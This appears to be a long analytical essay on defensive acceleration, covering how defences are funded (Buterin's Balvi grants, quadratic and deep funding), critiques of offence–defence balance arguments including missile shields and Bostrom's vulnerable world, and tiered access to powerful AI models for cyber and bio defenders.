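A company will build a defence if it can charge the people the defence protects, but much of d/acc depends on public goods, which are hard to charge for. Suppose an openly published vaccine design would cost $2 million and be worth $1 to each of 10 million people. The benefit is five times the cost, but no single person's dollar decides whether the work happens, so each can sensibly wait for others to pay. A company could fund the work by patenting the design and selling doses, but that would put one company in charge of the defence, which Buterin wants to avoid.

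Governments can solve this problem at home by taxing everyone, as they have done to fund much of the research behind modern vaccines. But when the benefit is global, governments are also tempted to wait for others to act. Bostrom called the reduction of extinction risks a global public good and wanted an international arrangement for sharing the cost fairly. No such arrangement exists for most of the technologies on Buterin's map, so their progress depends largely on whoever is willing to act before the others do.

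Sandberg finds some comfort in this, because a useful project needs only one funder. If ten funders judge a good project independently and each has a 20% chance of seeing its value, the chance that at least one pays for it is 89%. But the same calculation applies to a harmful project that each funder has a 20% chance of mistaking for a safe one. Having many independent funders is a clear advantage only if each is more likely to recognise a protective project than to mistake a harmful one for safe. Projects that publish everything need particular care, since nobody can withdraw a design once others have copied it.

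#### Buterin's grants

Buterin became a large funder by accident. In 2021 the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him a huge number of their coins unasked, and the price then soared. According to Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research*, he gave coins then worth $1 billion to Crypto Relief, a fund the entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal had started during India's second Covid wave. Crypto Relief later allocated $100 million to Covid research projects Buterin chose, and the following year it granted him another $90 million.

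Buterin used this money to set up Balvi, a fund for work on Covid and other airborne diseases. Its main condition is that projects must be open source, so that others can inspect, copy and improve the results. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin 100 Mln Shiba Inu Fund Backs Anti COVID Efforts* reported that one of Balvi's first grants was $2.5 million for RaDVaC, a group that designs vaccines for others to make. Balvi has since supported work on air quality, testing, masks and early detection of epidemics.

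Its most advanced vaccine project is PVX-001, an open-source Covid vaccine from the Indian company PopVax. In 2026, Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* reported that PopVax had designed the vaccine with the help of AI and that it was heading for clinical trials in Australia. Buterin said that open vaccines let the whole world help make them and understand their medical properties. The trials will have to show whether PVX-001 is safe and effective. Even if it is, it will arrive years after Covid did, so its main value for d/acc may be as practice for the next open vaccine, which should take much less time if PopVax can reuse its methods.

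Balvi can back odd or unprofitable ideas quickly because it does not need to satisfy investors or a parliament. But it decentralises the results much more than the decisions, since one man chose which defences to fund. His money came from a lucky windfall in a joke currency, which other funders can't plan on.

#### Entrepreneur First

Venture investors offer a steadier source of money for defences that somebody will buy. Matt Clifford's def/acc programme at Entrepreneur First took founders before they had a company, or sometimes even an idea. According to Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, the firm paid their living costs for 12 weeks while they looked for a co-founder and a plan. In exchange, it got an option to invest $250,000 in the company. It then spent another 12 weeks helping them prepare to raise money from other investors. Microsoft gave the start-ups cloud computing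 credits to train and run AI models.

This arrangement suits a product such as software that detects intruders in a bank's network, because the bank gets most of the benefit and will pay for it, but it works badly for an open vaccine design. Software security also has richer backers, including the AI companies, than most other defences. A def/acc programme can therefore meet its own goals, with companies that grow and raise money, while the defences that most need help remain unfunded.

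### Matching money to what people want

Buterin's longer-term answer is to let many people direct a shared pool of money. With the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl, he published a formula in 2018 for what is now known as quadratic funding, the method behind Gitcoin Grants. A sponsor, such as a foundation, pays for the top-ups. Before any scaling, each project should receive

**total = (sum of the square roots of the gifts)²**

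If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project's total is $10,000. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the total is $100, so the project gets no top-up. In practice the pool is limited, so the organisers scale the top-ups to fit. If they can afford only a tenth of the full top-ups, the project with 100 donors gets $990 instead of $9,900.

The square roots are meant to correct for people giving too little. Without a top-up, a self-interested person stops giving when another dollar would bring them less than a dollar of benefit. In a group of 100 similar people, that dollar would still be worth about $100 to the group as a whole.

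If *S* is the sum of the square roots, the formula implies that one more dollar from a person who has given *c* raises the project's total by *S*/√*c* dollars. That person therefore stops giving when each extra dollar of total funding is worth √*c*/*S* dollars to them. These fractions add up to one across all the donors, so the last dollar of funding is worth one dollar to the whole group, which is the point at which an economist would want the spending to stop.

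This result depends on an unlimited pool, and on donors who know what a project is worth to them and decide separately. Donors can easily coordinate instead. When a project already has 100 donors giving $1 each, another $1 gift raises its total by $201. Somebody with $100 and a project of their own can therefore open 100 accounts, give $1 from each, and receive $10,000. Groups of real people can do much the same by agreeing to support each other's projects. Organisers can check identities and reduce the top-up for donors who always give together, but somebody has to run the checks and decide what counts as cheating.

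Quadratic funding has another problem even when donors are honest. In *d/acc*, Buterin accepts the common criticism that it quickly becomes a popularity contest. Projects have to spend a lot of effort campaigning, and visible ones, such as apps, do better than the obscure software they rely on. In the fourth round of Gitcoin Grants, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers.

This is a serious handicap for defence. People who are spared an epidemic usually don't know it, so they don't donate out of gratitude, and money will tend to go to familiar threats. The formula also measures how much support a project has, not how well it protects people. Buterin has observed that a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war. A sponsor who wants to fund only defence must therefore decide which projects are eligible, which brings back some of the central judgement that the formula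 was supposed to replace.

One alternative is to let experts decide. Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, lets a smaller group of chosen members reward work that has already proved useful. Buterin thinks this makes funding less of a popularity contest but gives more weight to personal ties with the voters.

His own latest attempt is deep funding, which asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to a particular result, and by how much. This is easier than judging what a project is worth to humanity. He cites a well-known study in which people offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000, which suggests that people are bad at judging total value.

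The answers feed into a map of which projects depend on which others. Suppose a secure messaging app earns $100, and jurors credit 40% of its success to an encryption library. The library gets $40. If half of the library's value came from an older piece of code, $20 of that goes to whoever maintains it, even if the app's users have never heard of them.

A large map contains far more comparisons than jurors could make, so each juror sees only a small random sample and can spend a long time on each question. Anyone may submit an AI model that fills in the rest. The organisers then combine the models, weighting them so that the combined result best fits the jurors' answers. This should make it harder for a single biased model to distort how the money is divided, though a mistake that most jurors share would also appear in the results.

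Deep funding probably suits software best, because programs usually list the other programs they use. A vaccine or an air filter has no such list, and researchers argue for years about who deserves credit for a discovery. Deep funding also pays for contributions to results that already exist. A defence against a threat that has not yet appeared has no such result, so someone still has to pay for it in advance.

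## Whether a technology favours attack or defence

Anyone who pays for a defence in advance has to judge whether it will help defenders more than attackers. The offence–defence balance, or attack cost divided by defence cost, is hard to use for this because it depends on the attacker, the aim and the target, and so cannot be worked out by examining the defence alone. For example, a burglar might need to spend ten times the price of a lock to beat it, but the ratio would be much lower if he could put a brick through the window, and different again if he only wanted the bicycle in the front garden.

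### Two countries, two balances

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter The Course Correct, argues against "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that societies can make themselves safe from dangerous technologies mainly by speeding up defensive ones. The author still wants some defensive acceleration, and thinks it suits cases where everyone knows in advance who the attacker will be, such as a lone terrorist trying to start an epidemic. Rivalries between countries are harder cases, because either side might attack first.

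In the essay's example, an invented country called Countryland is thinking of seizing half of another, Nationplace, which is mountainous. The invasion would cost Countryland three times what Nationplace would have to spend to stop it, so the balance is 3:1 in favour of defence. If Countryland wanted all of Nationplace, the balance might be only 1:1, because Nationplace has too few people to guard the whole country. A modest improvement in Nationplace's defences could therefore tempt Countryland to try the larger invasion.

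The balance is different again if Nationplace attacks. Countryland is exposed, and Nationplace has spent its money on attacking forces, so an invasion would cost Nationplace a sixth of what Countryland would need to spend to stop it (1:6). Following the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, the author multiplies the two balances to get a "compound" one: 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2. Because this is below one, the author concludes that both countries would rather attack than defend. Countryland then builds walls that change the second balance from 1:6 to 1:1. The product rises to 3, and the author concludes that both would now rather defend.

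Neither conclusion follows. If *a* and *d* are Countryland's costs of attacking and defending, and *A* and *D* are Nationplace's, the product can be rearranged:

**(a/D) × (A/d) = (a/d) × (A/D)**

The right-hand side compares each country's cost of attacking with its own cost of defending. A product below one means that attack is cheaper than defence for at least one country, but not necessarily for both. In the essay's figures, Countryland pays 3 to attack and 6 to defend, while Nationplace pays 1 for either and has no reason to prefer attack. The author gets a different answer by noting that Nationplace has a sixfold advantage over Countryland when attacking and only a threefold advantage when defending, but a country deciding how to spend its money should compare its own costs.

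The author says the walls make Nationplace's attack more expensive, and that the cost of this attack would have to rise from 1 to 6 to bring the balance to 1:1. Countryland's costs have not changed, so attacking still costs it half as much as defending. If the walls made Countryland's defence cheaper instead, the product would be the same but the incentives would be different.

| Case | Countryland's attack ÷ its defence | Nationplace's attack ÷ its defence | Product |
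|---|---|---|---|
| Before the walls | 3/6 = 0.5 | 1/1 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Walls make Nationplace's attack dearer | 3/6 = 0.5 | 6/1 = 6 | 3 |
| Walls make Countryland's defence cheaper | 3/1 = 3 | 1/1 = 1 | 3 |

Even the corrected comparison leaves out a lot. An attack can replace defence only if it removes the threat, and a government may refuse a cheap war because of the people it would kill.

The essay is more convincing when it warns that a defence against one enemy can help another. In its example, a third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon but has never used it because it fears the disease would spread back across the border. Countryland's walls remove that fear. Walls that keep out germs are far-fetched, but a state that had secretly vaccinated its own people would also have much less to fear from releasing a disease.

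The author supposes that the balance with Stateground is now 1:50, and averages it with Countryland's 3:1 by taking the square root of their product. The result is about 1:4, which suggests attack has the advantage in the region as a whole. This kind of average can easily mislead. If Countryland had three more neighbours, each with a balance of 3:1, the average would rise to about 1.1 and appear to favour defence, even though Stateground would be just as dangerous. The author accepts that nobody has settled how to combine balances.

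### Jervis's two questions

Military theorists have argued about these problems for nearly fifty years. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis published an influential account of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, even if none of them wants a war. He thought the severity of the dilemma depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether other states can tell which one a country is preparing for.

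Jervis split the first question into two parts. One is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. This mostly affects arms races. The other is whether states, with the forces they already have, do better to strike first or to wait. This matters most in a crisis, when a government that expects an attack may decide to attack first. Combining his two main questions gives four possible situations.

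| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell attack from defence** | The most dangerous case: even peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | Peaceful states can be fairly secure, but may still alarm each other |
| **Others can tell them apart** | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can show their intentions and will get some warning | The safest case |

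Europe before the First World War came close to the most dangerous case, mainly because its leaders believed that whoever moved first would win quickly. They hurried to mobilise, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that if leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. A defence can therefore fail to calm a crisis if the other side does not know about it or does not believe it works.

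The second question is harder to answer by looking at equipment. Jervis counted forts, warning systems and Russia's unusually wide railway gauge as mainly defensive, because none of them can occupy a neighbour's land. But Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its army. Germany's new forts on its western border also made it more dangerous to the countries to its east. In 1936, its foreign minister expected the forts to change the politics of central Europe, because France would no longer be able to march into Germany to help its allies there.

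Jervis still thought the distinction was useful, because people can often judge whether a weapon helps attackers or defenders more. In the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify most of its Pacific islands. Fortified bases would have protected the islands, but they would also have helped an American fleet reach Japan. Giving up these defences made both countries safer until Japan left the agreements in the 1930s.

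A partial improvement in defence may also leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. The states do worst when attack has a middling advantage, because they need large armies to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails. A new defence could therefore do harm if it only reduced a large attack advantage to a middling one. The model is a poor guide to nuclear war or engineered viruses, where a quick attack could also be the most destructive.

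### Why more investment can help attackers first

The balance also depends on how much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find that when attackers and defenders increase their investment together, the increase in many conflicts helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model of an invasion shows why. In one example, a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one division to fight effectively, and attackers need twice the defenders' strength to break through. The defender spreads its forces evenly because it does not know where the attack will come, while the attacker concentrates its own.

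If each side has one division, the defender has a tenth of a division at each crossing. The attacker sends its whole division to one crossing, and about 0.8 of a division gets through. With three divisions each, about 1.2 get through. But with five each, the defender has half a division at every crossing. No crossing is then held thinly enough for the attacker to exploit, so the attack fails everywhere.

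Garfinkel and Dafoe see something similar in Germany's invasion of France in 1940. France had fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but had not extended it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany's plan exploited this gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

The same reasoning applies to software flaws. If a program has *N* flaws, and each side independently finds *x* of them at random, the attacker can expect to have

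**x × (1 − x/N)**

flaws that the defender has missed. In a program with 100 flaws, that is nine if each side finds 10, and 25 if each finds 50. It falls back to nine if each finds 90, and to none if both find them all. The formula assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds and that programmers add no new ones. If both sides use similar tools they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. How far AI bug-finding has moved real software along this curve is a question for evidence.

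This counts against speeding up both sides equally when they are near the start of the curve. If each side goes from finding 10 flaws to 20, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises from nine to 16. If only the defender improves, that number falls from nine to eight. As long as the attacker still finds only 10, every further 10 flaws the defender finds remove one more usable flaw, so a funder who can help defenders alone gets a steady benefit from the start.

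The pattern holds only if full protection at any one point stops an attack there, and the defender eventually has the resources to fully protect every point. Before then, there must be gaps, and an attacker must be able to gain something from a single gap.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can meet the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a defender can fire only so many at once before they get in each other's way. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target, and the defender fires one at each incoming missile, then on average two missiles will get through when the attacker fires 10, and 20 will get through when it fires 100. Equal growth on both sides therefore helps the attacker at every scale. Firing two interceptors at each missile would cut the 20 to four, but that could still be catastrophic if the missiles carried nuclear warheads.

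### When protection makes war more likely

Missile shields appear on Buterin's map of defensive technology, and a shield that stops ordinary rockets from hitting a town is clearly defensive. Nuclear missiles are different because the countries that have them rely on deterrence. Jervis considered defence against a nuclear attack impossible, but saw that the threat of retaliation could serve much the same purpose, since neither side gains by striking first if the other can always strike back.

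A missile shield can weaken the threat of retaliation even if it would fail against a full attack. Suppose a country has 400 warheads and its rival has a shield that stops 90% of incoming warheads. If the country fires everything, 40 warheads get through and the rival is ruined. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 360 warheads on the ground, and the country fires back with the remaining 40, only four get through. The shield is therefore much more valuable to a country that starts the war, which gives the other country a reason to build more warheads or to fire early in a crisis.

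The same interceptors can have the opposite effect if they protect missile silos, because they make retaliation more certain and a first strike less attractive. For this reason, some arms-control experts in the 1970s opposed interceptors around cities but supported them around missile fields.

Golden Dome, the national missile shield that Donald Trump presented in May 2025, has revived the argument. Earlier that month, China and Russia called the plan "deeply destabilizing" and accused the United States of seeking the ability to strike first, as Liang (2025) reported in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*. In 2018, Vladimir Putin had announced new nuclear weapons that he said would counter American defences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome*. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome* lists an undersea torpedo and a nuclear-powered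 cruise missile among the Russian projects, and attributes China's larger missile force partly to American defences.

*Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, defends the plan as a reasonable next step after decades of work by both parties. It adds that Russia and China have been building their own air and missile defences. This makes their complaint look selective, and China would probably want more missiles anyway. But American safety depends more on whether the shield leads to more weapons aimed at the United States than on whether the complaint is sincere. Russia's spending on a nuclear torpedo is better evidence of its fears than its statements are, because such a weapon makes most sense as a way round a missile shield.

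The shield could also work well against one opponent and badly against another. North Korea has few long-range missiles, and a shield that stopped most of them might save a city. Russia has enough to overwhelm it and could build more.

Nuclear shelters can also alarm a country's rivals, mainly when that country is able to strike first. A government that expects its people to survive a nuclear war may take greater risks, and its rivals may fear that it will. Jervis classed measures that protect cities, including passive ones such as shelters, as mainly helping the attacker when peace depends on the threat of retaliation. Switzerland has roughly as many shelter places as residents, but no neighbour treats them as preparation for an attack, because Switzerland has no nuclear weapons.

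Buterin's preferred form of resilience, equipment that lets people live without long supply chains, seems less risky than shelters because it is unlikely to persuade a leader that a nuclear war is worth fighting. It would save lives after a war but do little to protect a capital from the blast. Private bunkers for leaders are more worrying, because they protect only the people who would decide to start a war.

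### Tabarrok's case that the balance rarely shifts

These dangers would matter less if technology hardly ever changed the balance. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks this has been roughly true in the past. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. Reading a genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. Between 1400 and 2013, armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes, but the share of the world's people who died in war each year fluctuated with almost no long-run trend.

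Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers and defenders are usually the same people. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers need to keep their own computers secure. A technology that makes invading easier also makes the invader easier to invade.

War deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence, however. The First World War killed millions of soldiers partly because defence was so strong that neither side could break through, while a conquest in which the victim surrenders within days may kill very few. Deaths could therefore stay level even if the balance shifted a lot. Cannon that could knock down castle walls changed who could hold territory in Europe, whether or not they changed the death rate. A long-run average can also hide brief periods when attackers had the advantage, and people conquered in such a period may never get their country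 back.

The biological evidence is also weak because major attacks are rare. If cheaper tools had raised the yearly chance of one from 0.1% to 1%, there would still be an 82% chance of seeing none in 20 years, compared with 98% at the old level of risk. Twenty years without a major attack would therefore be only weak evidence that the risk had not risen.

Tabarrok's evidence for a stable balance between attack and defence is better in cybersecurity, because attacks are common enough to count. But by his own figures, American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, to nearly five times its starting level. He points out that this roughly matched the growth of the online economy, so the burden did not get much heavier. Even so, the balance held because people kept working on defence, which d/acc supporters want to speed up.

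*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* centres on this kind of adaptation. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to kill an American president, but the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any countermeasure that cost less than losing the carrier. People who predict disaster from a new weapon often forget that its targets will change their behaviour, much as people who predicted that oil shortages would cause collapse forgot about substitutes.

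This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume defences will stay the same. But the value of a carrier only sets an upper limit on what the navy would pay to protect it. If protecting each carrier cost another $5 billion, the navy might stop building them, and drones would have changed the balance of power even if they had never sunk a ship.

Adaptation can also come too late. John F. Kennedy was riding in an open car when a man with a rifle killed him in 1963, and later presidents rode in cars with armoured roofs. The United States could learn from his death because it had another president within hours. An engineered epidemic might not leave enough time to learn from it.

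Defences are most likely to adapt quickly when one organisation is responsible for the target and can afford to protect it. The Secret Service, for example, has a budget and a short list of people to protect. Nobody has the same responsibility for the air in the world's offices and schools, or for free software that thousands of companies use. Defences for these are often public goods, so the automatic adjustment that Tabarrok expects is least reliable in the areas where d/acc supporters most want to spend money.

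### Naming the attacker, the target and the period

Specialists in international relations have also had trouble with general claims about the balance between attack and defence. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) advised them to stop trying to define a single balance, although he had defended the theory for years. He preferred separate theories for pairs of states, for regions and for the whole world. Some scholars counted only technology as part of the balance, while others added geography, military doctrine and diplomacy. Critics said the broader definitions included so much that the theory's main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, became true by definition. Several researchers had also tested whether the balance could explain who wins battles or how often wars break out, and concluded that it couldn't.

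These failures count against saying that an era, or a whole field such as AI, favours attack, but much less against a claim that names an attacker, a target and a period. "Missile shields are defensive" is too vague to test. Engineers can estimate whether Golden Dome would stop five North Korean missiles aimed at American cities in 2035, and intelligence agencies can estimate how many more warheads Russia would have by then because of it. The shield might work, and Russia might build hundreds more warheads. A government would then have to weigh the protection against the extra warheads, which it could not do with a single ratio.

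The same technology can favour attack at first and defence later. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a better bug-finding tool that everyone has helps attackers while most flaws are still undiscovered, and helps defenders once they have fixed most of them. A funder who expects the tool to favour defenders in five years still needs a plan for the years before that, such as giving defenders the tool early.

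Some of Buterin's favourite technologies are much easier to judge. One example is the claim that better ventilation in schools would slow an unfamiliar airborne virus in the months before a vaccine arrives. This claim specifies a threat, a target and a period, and researchers can test much of it on the viruses that children catch every winter. Testing it also doesn't require predicting how a rival army would respond, which is the hardest part of judging a missile shield.

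## Why power should be spread out, and when defence needs central control

A school can improve its ventilation without relying on a government or a large company, and Buterin values that independence for political reasons. He argues in *d/acc* that decentralised, democratic and liberal societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually "rule by the strongest".

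Whether defence needs central control depends on how hard it is for a small community to stay independent. If a town can hold off an army ten times the size of its own, a conqueror must suffer heavy losses to take each town, and most towns will probably keep their own laws. If attack is easy, each town needs a strong protector, who can demand taxes, soldiers and obedience in return. Protectors may then fight each other until one controls the region.

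### Mountains, seas and steppes

Buterin's evidence is mostly geographical, because mountains and seas made defence easier long before people thought of steering technology. *My techno-optimism* contrasts Switzerland, the Zomia highlands of Southeast Asia, and countries protected by the sea with the open grasslands of the Eurasian steppe.

He credits Switzerland's survival to both mountains and "excellent political strategy", and the strategy may have mattered more. A French army conquered the country in 1798 despite the Alps and replaced the self-governing cantons with a central government. After Napoleon's defeat, the great powers recognised Swiss neutrality, partly because a neutral buffer suited them. In the Second World War, the Swiss army planned to hold the Alps and give up most of the lowlands, where most people lived. That made an invasion less attractive, but Switzerland also traded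 with Germany and let it send goods through the Alpine tunnels.

Zomia covers the highlands of mainland Southeast Asia and south-west China. The political scientist James C. Scott argued that many of its people descend from those who fled the taxes, forced labour and conscription of lowland kingdoms. If he is right, the hills attracted people who already wanted to live without a king, so we can't tell how much the terrain shaped their politics. Not everyone in the hills was free, since the Nuosu of the Liangshan mountains kept slaves until the 1950s and captured many of them in raids. Scott also thought his account stopped applying after about 1950, when roads, aircraft and telephones let governments reach the hills. This supports Buterin's view that technology affects who can stay independent, though in this case the technology helped governments.

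For sea powers, Buterin draws on the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts maritime countries with continental ones. Britain fits well because the Channel let it manage without a large standing army, which a king might have used against Parliament. But Britain also used its navy to conquer much of the world, and Japan, another island country, had military rulers for centuries. The steppe has exceptions too. The Zaporozhian Cossacks of what is now Ukraine, many of whom had escaped serfdom, elected their leaders, and Mongolia has held competitive elections since 1990.

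A fairer test would compare many places instead of a few famous ones. The economists Nathan Nunn and Diego Puga did this for income and found that rugged land usually makes a country poorer, but in Africa it goes with higher incomes, probably because it helped people hide from slave raiders. This is good evidence that easy defence protects people from predators, but it doesn't show that the people protected go on to govern themselves well.

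The strongest counterexamples to Buterin's argument are North Korea and communist Albania. Both are mountainous, and Albania's dictator, Enver Hoxha, also built well over 100,000 concrete bunkers across the country. The bunkers made Albania harder to invade but did not protect the people he imprisoned. Switzerland, by contrast, has long relied on part-time soldiers who keep their rifles at home, and for centuries the cantons ran their own forces.

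The strength of Buterin's argument seems to depend on who controls the defence. It works best for defences that small groups can use without their rulers' help, such as encryption and air filters, and is much weaker for a national missile shield.

### Danger from the centre

Buterin also thinks the central authority can itself be the danger. His Covid examples are disputed, and China's Great Leap Forward is a stronger example. Around 1960, local officials exaggerated harvests to please their superiors, and the government took grain based on those figures. Tens of millions of people starved, and nobody outside the Communist Party had the power to stop it.

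Buterin expects AI to make this danger worse. The Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away" means that the ruler of a large empire cannot watch everyone. Modern transport reduced the protection that distance gave, and AI could remove the limit on how many people a government can watch. In 2023 OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees. Buterin fears that similar technology could let 500 politicians, or a board of five, control a whole country. Earlier dictatorships usually left some remote place where opponents could regroup, but one that relied on AI might not, so it could last forever.

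Vitalik Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to be responsible if a superintelligence ever causes a disaster. Safety laws may not prevent this, because he expects governments to exempt their own armed forces.

His followers seem to share some of this fear. He asked them about three possible monopolists on each of three platforms, and in all nine polls more respondents chose delaying advanced AI than a monopoly. He concluded that people don't trust any particular institution with so much power.

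Delay winning all nine polls is weaker evidence than it seems. Similar people probably follow him on all three platforms, and some may have voted in several polls, so the same bias could affect all nine results. If two-thirds of his followers preferred delay, it would win all nine polls of 100 followers each more than 99% of the time, whatever everyone else thought.

The question also left out who would enforce the delay. Enforcing it on every company and army in the world for ten years would require a very powerful authority. People who voted for delay because they feared a monopoly on AI may therefore have been voting to concentrate power in that authority.

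### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes the best-known case for such an authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Humanity was lucky with nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. A government could ban nuclear physics, but students would guess why, and spies or careless employees would leak the secret. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Even in his optimistic version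 of this scenario, attackers destroy many cities, and the police raid homes and execute people for possessing banned materials.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
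- No institution can reliably solve global problems when countries' vital interests conflict.
- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

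Ordinary policing would not be enough if nuclear weapons were easy to make. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would use one. That is about 800 people worldwide. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight, each of whom could destroy a city. Only near-constant monitoring of everybody could catch nearly all of them.

Bostrom's argument is still compatible with d/acc, because he says a vulnerability ends once people can afford a technology that prevents unacceptable damage. If a defence stopped 99% of the attacks that the police missed, the expected number of successful attacks would fall from eight to 0.08. Even if the police caught only 90% of attackers, the same defence would keep the expected number below one. Better defence can therefore reduce how much monitoring a society needs. Bostrom suspects that no such defence against nuclear explosions is possible.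 Defence against engineered viruses is more promising, because clean air and vaccines can limit their spread.

Monitoring also creates the risk that a tyrant takes control of the authority in charge. If the chance of this were 1% each year, it would be about 40% over 50 years. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

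Bostrom also suggests narrower controls. Governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. This would control one important step without filming everybody's daily life, but it would give those companies and their regulators power over who can do research.

### Choosing the defenders

Trusted access is a similar compromise for AI models. In *Asymmetry by Design*, Ee and colleagues (2025) argue for it in cybersecurity, where they call it differential access. They criticise AI companies for thinking much more carefully about how criminals might misuse a model than about which defenders need it. Withholding a model from everyone can leave defenders worse off, because attackers may steal it, build their own or use an open model that is only slightly behind. Ee and colleagues call this an "offensive overhang".

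They want access to narrow as models become more dangerous. Developers would promote weaker models widely, and might publish them, but would offer stronger ones in tiers. Makers of operating systems and security products could use almost all of a model's capabilities. Smaller security firms and researchers could use it to write a program that demonstrates a flaw, but not to plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else would get the model with its usual restrictions. For the most dangerous systems, only a few defenders would have any access.

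Large software suppliers get access first because one of their fixes can protect millions of customers. Even so, Ee and colleagues accept that tiered access may widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are attractive targets, but many can't afford even basic security. Defenders with access also become more attractive targets, since a thief who steals their login can use the model.

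#### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI applies the idea to biology with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. It launched the model in April 2026 for approved business customers in the United States. At the end of May it added Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that gives developers free use of the model to build tools such as outbreak models and early-warning systems. Selected agencies of the United States and its allies get access through a separate route.

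The first users include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which helps companies spot dangerous DNA orders, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on treatments for new biological threats. Another is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines.

OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* explains how to apply, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the conditions for using the June version of the model.

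| Question | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|
| Who can apply to the programme? | Universities, non-profits, government-linked bodies, small and medium-sized companies and other qualified teams, from any country |
| What does OpenAI check? | That the organisation has a legitimate purpose, a credible project, sound oversight and control over who uses the model |
| What must users do? | Limit the model to staff who need it, guard against misuse by insiders and remove access when somebody no longer needs it |
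| What happens to the results? | Applicants must explain how they will share them, and OpenAI gives priority to those with a clear plan |
| What can OpenAI do later? | Monitor use, ask for information, narrow access or withdraw it |
| What if OpenAI refuses? | It gives no detailed feedback, but applicants can revise their proposal and try again |

Vetting matters more here than it would for an ordinary chatbot, because approving the wrong organisation would remove much of the protection. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer advanced biology questions that its general models might refuse, though the model should still reject malicious requests for help with weapons. OpenAI looks for misuse but does not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers as the model writes them.

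The sharing condition brings the programme closer to d/acc, since people OpenAI would never admit can still use what its chosen defenders publish. But OpenAI writes the rules, judges the applications and can change its mind.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme shows how this can go wrong for an individual. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, describes how an approved user lost access through a fault that OpenAI acknowledged. The user had to apply for verification again, and the system ruled them ineligible. Support staff said they could not change the result. A second user reported the same problem on 19 August. These are only the users' own accounts, but an independent appeal would be useful in cases like this.

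#### When a government chooses

A government can overrule the company. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations, many of them in a programme called Project Glasswing. It then proposed adding about 70 more. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reported that officials objected on security grounds. Some also worried that the new users would leave too little computing power for the government's own use of Mythos. The security objection may have been sound, but the government was also competing for computing power with the defenders it was excluding.

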